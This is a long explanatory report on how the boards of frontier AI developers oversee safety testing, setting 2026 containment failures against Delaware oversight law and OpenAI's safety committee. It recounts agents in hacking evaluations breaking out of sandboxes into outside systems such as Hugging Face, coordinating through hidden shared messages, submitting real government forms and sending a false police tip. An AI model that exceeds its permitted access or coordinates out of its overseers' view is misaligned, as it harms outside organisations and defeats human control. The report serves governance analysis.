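# How Boards of AI Developers Oversee Safety Testing and the Disclosure of Incidents

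## Frontier AI developers, their safety tests and their boards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are frontier developers. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, to decide what protections a model needs before its public release. In 2026 some of these tests went wrong, and the models entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing. All four companies disclosed hacking incidents within about six months, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

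Executives and their technical staff run these tests. The directors, who sit above the executives and answer for the company as a whole, oversee the testing, and most would not know how to run a test themselves. To understand what oversight could mean for a hacking test, readers need to know roughly how such a test works and who gives orders to whom inside the company.

### Agents, evaluations and testing environments

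A language model on its own produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and letting it carry out a task over many steps. The model issues a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. This loop can run for a long time without anyone watching.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in dangerous ways. Many tests of hacking ability use the capture-the-flag challenge, a format from the training of human security experts that Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The evaluators give the model a fictional scenario, hide secret information (the "flag") on another machine on the network, and instruct the model to break in and fetch it, without specifying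 how. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges. ExploitGym, the much harder set that OpenAI was using in July 2026, has 898 tasks.

All this happens inside a testing environment, or sandbox, which consists of the computers, networks and permissions within which a developer trains or evaluates a model. It is meant to be cut off from real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They execute whatever action the model chooses, such as editing a PowerPoint, but they accept only certain kinds of code and limit what the model can access outside the sandbox. In some tests OpenAI also turns off the internet connection. The isolation can be partial, however. OpenAI's agents still needed to install software packages, so the company let them reach an internal service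 that supplied packages and was itself connected to the internet.

### Why a test can do harm

Developers protect a released model by training it to decline certain requests and by adding monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for forbidden uses. These added protections interfere with tests of the model's ability. If a classifier stops a model from breaking into a practice server, the developer learns that the classifier works but learns very little about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the classifier. OpenAI (2026) ran its July test without the classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to estimate the models' maximal ability.

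Developers differ in how many safeguards they switch off for tests. OpenAI ran its models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests. The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems kept their safety training and lacked only the classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without that training.

Without these protections, safety depends on containing the testing environment. Anthropic says that testing of this kind is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. A classifier that blocks the model spoils the test result, but a monitor that only alerts a member of staff doesn't affect the result until that person steps in. The need to measure ability is therefore a poor reason for running a hacking test without monitoring.

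Running many agents at once adds to the risk. A set of several hundred tasks requires at least several hundred agents, and a developer in a hurry will run many of them at the same time. More than 1,200 agents were running in the test environment from which the July attack came, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. At this scale, behaviour that is rare in any single run can occur several times. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, it found six that ended in an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same challenge, so the rate is a poor guide to other tests. Agents can also work together. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages on shared infrastructure. They then pooled discoveries and computing power across tests that the company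 had set up as separate.

The trouble can also arise outside hacking tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model whose task was to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it.

Some specialists want models to have internet access during some safety tests. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, the Israeli security company whose tests figured in incidents at all four developers, has argued that the best way to test some models' hacking ability may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agrees, Bloomberg reports. Lahav has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute's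 agreement suggests that the case for realistic testing doesn't depend on that interest. Directors therefore can't count on the risk from internet access going away as testing matures.

### The incidents of 2026

- April: Anthropic's Claude models made the earliest of their intrusions into outside organisations during hacking tests, which Anthropic discovered only in July.
- May and August: An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website, according to Hoefer.
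- 11 July: OpenAI agents in a hacking test began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, as OpenAI later established.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 18 July: Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).
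- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion.
- 23 July: Anthropic began a review of its own hacking tests and stopped all of them the same day.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.
- 4 August: The UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test, as a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, recounts.
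- 11 August: Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that an incident at Meta involved the same vendor as incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.
- September: News broke that an OpenAI agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a case that Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe.
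- 25 September: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.
- Late September: OpenAI halted the training of its newest models, its second halt in three months by Mint's count.
- 26 September: Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.
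- 28 September: The research lab Transluce told the Canadian government of failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, which it did not confidently attribute to OpenAI, ABC News reports.
- October: Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip.
- 16 November: California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.
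- By 30 November: Google had acknowledged, after an enquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, according to Fischer and Presta.

### Who governs a developer

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect the directors, who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who picks the other executives. Below them are the teams that do the work. At a frontier developer, these include a security team, which guards the company's computers, and safety teams, which test the models and try to make them behave well. Boards meet only occasionally and cannot study everything, so they assign particular subjects to committees of a few directors. A safety committee oversees the safety and security of the company's models. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan,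 who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Unlike most companies, Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires the board to weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States, is dated 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Buyers of those shares have little say in how the company is governed. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general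 shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic announced when Narasimhan joined the board that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, citing the filing, that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It can replace directors, who can then replace him. Authority over a developer is generally indirect in this way, and a body that can replace directors may have no direct power over the executives they oversee.

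The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of the shares in OpenAI's commercial company and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, appoints and removes all of the company's directors. Within the company, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards to the chief executive, who decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, oversees the models and can halt a release that the chief executive has approved.

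A board's strongest power is to replace the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors have used it. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about AI safety had not prompted it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model, though it is better evidence that a board's formal power can fail when staff and investors side with the executive.

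### Oversight and management

Management runs the company, and directors oversee management by asking questions, setting limits, approving or refusing the largest decisions and, if necessary, replacing executives. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) describes the board's role as fitting the governance of AI to a company's strategy, resources and appetite for risk. The law firm is writing for companies that use AI. A developer's board faces a further difficulty, because the company's product can do damage before anyone has bought it.

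Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company network. The executives choose the set of challenges and decide whether to run it in-house or with an outside evaluator, which is a firm, non-profit or public body that tests a developer's models. Their staff build the environment, switch off the classifiers, check that no route leads to the internet, watch the logs and stop the run if something looks wrong. Directors should do none of this. Their work starts earlier and is more general. They ask how many tests run without safeguards and who, other than the team that built the environment, has checked that it is sealed. They might set a limit, such as requiring live monitoring for every test of this kind, and have the executives ask them for any exception. If a test reaches outside its environment anyway, they want to hear about it quickly, and if their limit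 was being ignored, they have to consider whether the right people are in charge.

A director needs no technical skill to ask whether anyone has checked that the test machines are isolated from the internet, and in this case that would have been the right question. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had known that the machines were online. Anthropic concluded that validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

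The companies' next steps also show the division of labour. Anthropic's halt of 23 July was a management decision, and the company did not say whether its directors were involved. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed research, and reported that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on those controls and their effect. Such briefings give directors information they can use for oversight, but whether oversight took place depends on what the directors asked and what they would have done if they had disliked the answers. OpenAI did not disclose either in its announcement.

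Three questions follow for the board of any frontier developer.

1. What must the board know? Somewhere between the tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported and the handful that made headlines lies the set that directors need to hear about, and someone has to draw the line in advance.
2. What must the board be able to stop? A release is one candidate, but most of the harm in 2026 came from models that were still under test, which a veto over releases does not reach.
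3. Whom must the company tell when a test harms outsiders? The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they depended on the developer to find out at all.

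## The legal duty of directors and officers to oversee safety

Delaware law sets a minimum for what a board must know. In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the duties its directors owe it, wherever the company operates. Most large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware.

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for its benefit. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must try in good faith to have a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must act on the warnings they receive. A company's charter can protect directors from owing damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, so it can't protect them when they fail in bad faith to oversee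 the company.

Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders must first persuade a judge that the directors couldn't make that decision fairly, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Most oversight cases end at this stage, without a trial. Because the judge at this stage assumes that the shareholders' specific factual allegations are true, the board failures described below are largely unproven.

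### How the courts built the duty

Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, who headed Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, approved a modest settlement. He wrote that directors had to make sure in good faith that an information and reporting system existed, though they could choose how detailed it was, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Allen thought this type of claim, which lawyers still call a Caremark claim, was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

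The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), and Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, restated the resulting test. It has two limbs:

- **No reporting system.** The directors completely failed to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. Plaintiffs usually argue this limb by pointing to "red flags", meaning warnings that reached the directors and that they knowingly disregarded.

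The directors in *Stone* won even though their bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. The board had set up a compliance programme and received periodic reports on it, and the failure of such a system does not prove that directors acted in bad faith.

### What the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled everything it had sold and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its managers had received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014. The directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well, but none of the positive tests appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings.

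Strine allowed the suit to proceed on the claim that the board had no reporting system. Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and did not require management to pass on safety reports. The directors answered that government inspectors visited the plants, employees had safety manuals, and the company commissioned audits. The court held that these measures existed at the management level and did not show whether the board had tried to inform itself. The directors also argued that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine found this telling because food safety was the central issue for a company with essentially one product.

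The 2021 case against Boeing's directors involved both limbs of the duty. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the full board didn't discuss it regularly, and that managers reported on it when they saw fit. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and put off their own investigation. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found that these allegations supported claims that the directors had no reporting system and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash.

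The shareholders and Boeing settled for $237.5 million and a set of reforms. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes that settlement and decides a second case. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. By then the company had a board committee for aerospace safety, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management had agreed to tell the committee or the full board of significant safety events within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The full board discussed safety at every meeting. The directors also knew that a major supplier was delivering defective parts, kept track of the plans to repair them, and approved a $100 million investment in the supplier. Zurn dismissed the claims. The settlement had given the directors a good defence, although it had not prevented another manufacturing failure.

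The directors of Teligent, a drug maker, had heard from management at various points about compliance with drug regulations. But according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court held that a system in which management decides whether and when to report falls below the minimum. It still dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, because the facts suggested that nobody had fully told them what the regulator's warning letters meant. When directors know less, it is harder to show that they ignored something but easier to show that they had no system for finding out.

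### Officers have the duty too

In *McDonald's* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, the senior executives who run a company, also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. An officer's duty normally covers only the part of the business that he or she runs. It includes reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

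The Court of Chancery has since applied the duty to other companies' officers. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that let claims proceed against directors and senior officers of eXp World Holdings who had allegedly failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

At a frontier developer, this duty would most obviously fall on the executive in charge of safety evaluations or security. If that executive learns that agents under test have been reaching the internet and tells no one more senior, the directors may have a defence because they didn't know, but the executive can't use that defence.

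### The argument for frontier developers

No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about the oversight of AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. The case for applying the duty to safety testing therefore rests on analogy with ice cream and aircraft:

1. A board must have a system that reports to it on the risks central to the company's business.
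2. For a frontier developer, harm done by models under test is such a risk.
3. The incidents of 2026 are warnings of that risk.
4. So a board that receives no regular reports on testing is exposed to an oversight claim.

The conclusion depends only on the first two premises, because a board can lack a reporting system even if nothing has gone wrong. The premise about warnings matters most for a board that receives reports but does not act on them.

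*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), written for the law firm Fenwick, comes close to this argument. It notes that courts have increasingly extended oversight claims to technological risks, and says AI may follow where it is "core or mission critical" to a company. It relies on a 2021 ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, which said that corporate governance "must evolve" as the risks and rules of cybersecurity developed. But the court dismissed the claims against Marriott's directors, so the ruling is better evidence of how courts might decide such cases in the future than of how they decide them now.

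### Breaches of law and business risks

Courts have been much more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company broke the law than when it took a risk that went badly. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued the bank's directors over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses, citing many public signs that the housing market was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed these claims, reasoning that companies exist to take business risks and that judges would end up second-guessing ordinary decisions if they held directors liable for failing to foresee the size of a risk.

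The SolarWinds case of 2022 is closer to AI testing. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's software and used it to reach customers, including US government agencies. Security was central to the company, which sold software for managing networks, but shareholders alleged that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. The court dismissed the case because the shareholders hadn't alleged that the directors knowingly let the company break the law, and because a board committee was responsible for cybersecurity, even if its reporting was poor.

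A frontier developer's directors could likewise argue that a hacking test is a business activity with a known risk, and that nobody at the company meant to break into anything. But at SolarWinds criminals from outside did the damage, while in the incidents of 2026 the developer's own model did it, on computers that the developer or its evaluator controlled. That makes these incidents more like the listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream. The line between law and business risk is also less firm than *Citigroup* suggests. Strine described the duty as covering a company's operational viability and financial performance as well as legal compliance, and Zurn asked in 2026 whether reports had alerted Boeing's board either to violations of law or to a risk of "serious corporate trauma". Her wording leaves room for a claim in which nobody broke a law, though a plaintiff who relied on it would have few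 successful examples to cite.

New statutes turn some safety practices into legal obligations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then to follow it. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models and the internal governance that will put the framework into practice. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. Directors of companies subject to these laws therefore can't describe safety as purely a matter of business judgement.

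This reply applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. The California act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusions of 2026 fell far short of that. Whether a leaky testing environment puts a developer in breach will often depend on what the developer promised in its framework, and vague promises are harder to breach. Even a clear breach doesn't make the directors liable unless they had no system for learning about it or knew and did nothing.

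When shareholders sued Blue Bell's directors, the directors cited the company's dealings with its regulators as evidence that the board oversaw safety, and the court rejected that defense. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's published framework and contract with an outside evaluator, even if required by statute, are poor evidence that the board itself receives reports.

### Is testing central to the business?

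Anthropic and OpenAI are close to single-product companies because each depends on training and selling AI models. Neither can responsibly release a new model without testing it. A serious containment failure can also stop work, as when Anthropic halted all its hacking tests in July and OpenAI halted the training of its newest models in September. The resemblance to Blue Bell is weaker at Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising and could survive the loss of a model. But Boeing isn't a single-product company either, so having other lines of business doesn't by itself rule out a similar duty for directors.

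An oversight suit is about harm to the company, and so far the harm to outsiders is easier to see than the harm to AI developers. Blue Bell ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on terms that hurt its existing shareholders. Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares to the public less than four months after disclosing its intrusions. This limits what shareholders could recover over the incidents of 2026, but it has less bearing on what a board should prepare for, since directors have to set up a reporting system before they know how large the loss will be.

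### Do the incidents of 2026 count as warnings?

After the 2026 Boeing ruling, a warning has to meet a demanding standard. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) interprets the ruling as requiring a red flag that clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored, and that closely relates to the harm that followed. Boeing's shareholders had treated years of reports on defects and repairs as red flags. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), reports that Zurn agreed with the company that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Their law firm represented Boeing, so they had reason to interpret the ruling in directors' favor, but the quoted words are the judge's.

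By this standard, the Hugging Face intrusion is a strong warning to directors about future escapes from testing environments, but a weak basis for a claim over the intrusion itself. A shareholder suing over the July attack would need to find something the directors knew beforehand. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI, reports one possible example in its *Sept 2026 Update* (2026). It says the company's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May, two months before the attack. If directors knew of the board and did nothing, a shareholder might argue that they ignored a warning. If staff knew and no rule required them to tell anyone senior, the complaint would be that the company lacked a reporting system. It would also matter whether anyone at the company was in a position to know. The campaign says OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were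 responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Since the summer, no director of a frontier developer can plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five developers, lists incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. An incident at a competitor gives a board reason to ask whether its own company's test machines are sealed, but it is a weaker warning than an incident at that company because it doesn't show whether they are.

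Directors who respond to a warning have a good defence even when the response fails. Boeing's board followed management's repairs closely, and Zurn counted this in the board's favour. OpenAI's pauses and its briefings of the Safety and Security Committee would probably help its directors in the same way, provided the minutes record what they asked and decided.

### Why the duty is hard to enforce

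Even a shareholder who established every premise would have to show bad faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* explains that even gross negligence isn't enough. The shareholder needs facts from which a judge could infer that directors knew they were failing in their duty. These usually come from the company's own records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose. Blue Bell's directors lost at the opening stage because the company's minutes didn't mention safety. Boeing's records, which filled many exhibits, did cover safety, and its directors prevailed as a result.

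So a careful board might set up a safety committee, receive a quarterly report on testing, ask a few questions and be safe from liability, whether or not the machines were in fact sealed. The duty reliably creates liability only for boards that didn't try to oversee safety. It is still of some use for the first of the board's questions, what it must know, because it gives directors a personal reason to insist on regular reports that management cannot withhold, though much less reason to ask whether those reports are any good.

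Directors who avoid information to protect themselves misread the law, because they weaken their position under one limb of the duty to strengthen it under the other. A plaintiff might still try to use what directors learn from better reporting against them. A shareholder who sued Microsoft's directors in June 2026 tried something like this, alleging that the board had received regular reports on the company's AI strategy. Nelles and colleagues report that Zurn rejected a comparable argument against Boeing because it would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

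Directors and officers also owe this duty to the company, so outsiders can't enforce it. Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI's directors for poor oversight, and neither could a person whose data an agent had copied. When Boeing's directors settled the suit over the crashes, the $237.5 million went to Boeing. Harm to outsiders counts under this duty only to the extent that it harms the company through fines, lawsuits, lost customers and interrupted work. An affected party has to rely on other law, which a later section covers.

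### The suits that shareholders have brought

Shareholders sued directors over AI in 2026, mostly about copyright. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI and D&O Exposure* (2026) describes a suit filed on 30 June against 14 directors and officers of Microsoft. The plaintiff accuses them of letting the company infringe copyright and of approving misleading statements about its AI products. A shareholder of the software company Adobe had filed a similar suit in April. *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Apple's executives and directors faced one in August over the material used to develop its AI services. The suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, covers biometric data as well as copyright and alleges that the board ignored red flags, according to *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger,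 2026). Three Microsoft investors also challenged the company's 2024 licensing deal with the start-up Inflection AI, according to *Microsoft Heads Face Derivative Action Over Inflection AI Deal* (Adlin, 2026).

None of these suits concerns safety testing. Plaintiffs' preference for copyright fits the rulings above, because copyright is a matter of legal compliance rather than business risk, and earlier suits by authors and publishers gave the directors notice. If a court finds that a developer broke the law during a test, plaintiffs could make the same argument in an oversight suit over testing. Companies' insurance for their directors may not cover such a suit indefinitely. The D&O Diary reports that some insurers have drafted exclusions for AI-related claims, although strong competition for customers currently makes them hard to impose.

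### Public benefit corporations and non-profit control

A public benefit corporation's directors have the same duty of oversight as any other Delaware board, but this legal form also requires them to balance different interests. A director of Anthropic may therefore treat harm that the next test might do to a company in Hugging Face's position as a reason to act, without first showing that it would cost Anthropic money. She can vote for slower and better-contained testing and cite the statute if investors complain.

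Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but the people affected can't enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A judge will uphold an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith when a court decides whether directors are liable for damages. The public benefit form therefore does far more to let directors act for safety than to let anyone force them to.

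Anthropic's new shareholders face an additional obstacle because Delaware generally requires a shareholder in a derivative suit to have held shares when the alleged wrong took place. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock when trading opened on 19 November ordinarily can't sue over tests that went wrong between April and July, but could sue over later failures.

OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule, which comes from its non-profit parent and the officials who supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure in October 2025 on the condition that its directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The attorneys general can enforce the terms, and the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors, so enforcement doesn't depend on a shareholder who has lost money.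 Outsiders without such a role have found OpenAI's charitable mission hard to enforce in court. MyJoyOnline's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, who had accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying that mission to enrich themselves. His complaint was about the company's turn to profit, so the verdict is little guide to how a court would treat neglect of safety.

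### Developers outside Delaware

SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been courting companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors. Since Texas changed its law in May 2025, shareholders of listed companies, and of others that opt in, must show that a director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. These companies may also require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, set at no more than 3% of the shares, to bring a derivative suit. Nevada similarly limits directors' personal liability to intentional misconduct, fraud and knowing violations of law.

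A board that would be liable in Delaware for knowingly ignoring a warning might well be liable in Texas too, because ignoring it could amount to intentional misconduct. The two states' laws probably differ more for a board that never set up a reporting system, since a Texas judge could regard that as neglect rather than intentional misconduct. Texas courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to be confident. Moving the headquarters or suing elsewhere wouldn't change the rule, because a California court hearing a derivative suit against the directors of a company incorporated in Texas generally applies Texas law to their duties.

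### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about boards than any of these laws. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the company, from the "management body in its supervisory function" (the board of directors in an American company) to the operational teams.

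A signatory can satisfy the commitment by giving oversight of these risks to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Named executives manage the risks in the parts of the business they run. A different executive, who isn't responsible for the research or products that create the risks, supports and monitors that work. Internal auditors or outside reviewers must also assure the supervisory body that the company's processes are adequate. The company must provide the staff, money, information and computing power for these roles, and encourage employees to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

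These commitments would have filled the gaps at Blue Bell, where no committee was responsible for food safety and no one had to report on it. They also address a weakness of the Delaware duty, since a board that hears from an independent reviewer can assess management's reports rather than just receive them. Signing doesn't make the commitments part of Delaware law, but a shareholder could cite a signatory's failure to appoint any overseer as evidence that its board hadn't tried to oversee safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

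## Board safety committees: powers, information and the decision to stop

A board can meet its duty of oversight with a safety committee that receives reports and asks questions. Such a committee may still be unable to stop a dangerous test. Whether it can depends on four conditions, which together define effective board authority:

1. Independence from management: the directors who decide don't work for the company, and the executives they oversee can't remove them.
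2. Power to halt: they can stop a test or a release without the chief executive's consent, and it stays stopped until they agree to restart it.
3. A right to information: bad news reaches them under a fixed rule, and not only from the executives whose work it concerns.
4. Competence: they have the knowledge, time and staff to recognise a poor answer.

A board that has power but is poorly informed can fail badly. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but by their own account they lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that while staff and investors were forcing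 Altman's return, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, was assuring investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. That assurance would comfort investors more than it would people who want directors to be able to overrule a chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has unusually strong powers, which are public because the attorneys general of Delaware and California required them before letting the company restructure. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement that a San Francisco court can enforce.

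The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. In early September 2026 he was the only foundation director who didn't, according to Not For Private Gain. All the others sat on both boards, so in supervising the company they were mostly supervising themselves. The agreements required a second foundation-only director by late October. The two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. California also required most of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide who qualifies. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on where their duties lie, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

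The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's published risk thresholds would allow the release. Its power to stop a test is less clear. The agreements mention only releases by name, but they also put the safety of "model development" under the committee's oversight and promise it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Testing is part of development, so on a natural reading the right extends to a hacking test. However, OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the right or said what it counts as a safety and security action. The committee also has less practical opportunity to stop a test, because it reviews releases but does not review tests unless a rule requires it.

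The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's suit, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony provides some evidence, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and delays that nobody resisted may have done the company little harm.

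Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get on safety and security. The weakness of this arrangement is that it entitles him only to what the directors receive. If management tells them nothing about agents that leave messages for one another, the agreement does not entitle Kolter to be told. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Because the company was investigating itself, this oversight mattered, and its quality depended on how many people the committee had to check the work.

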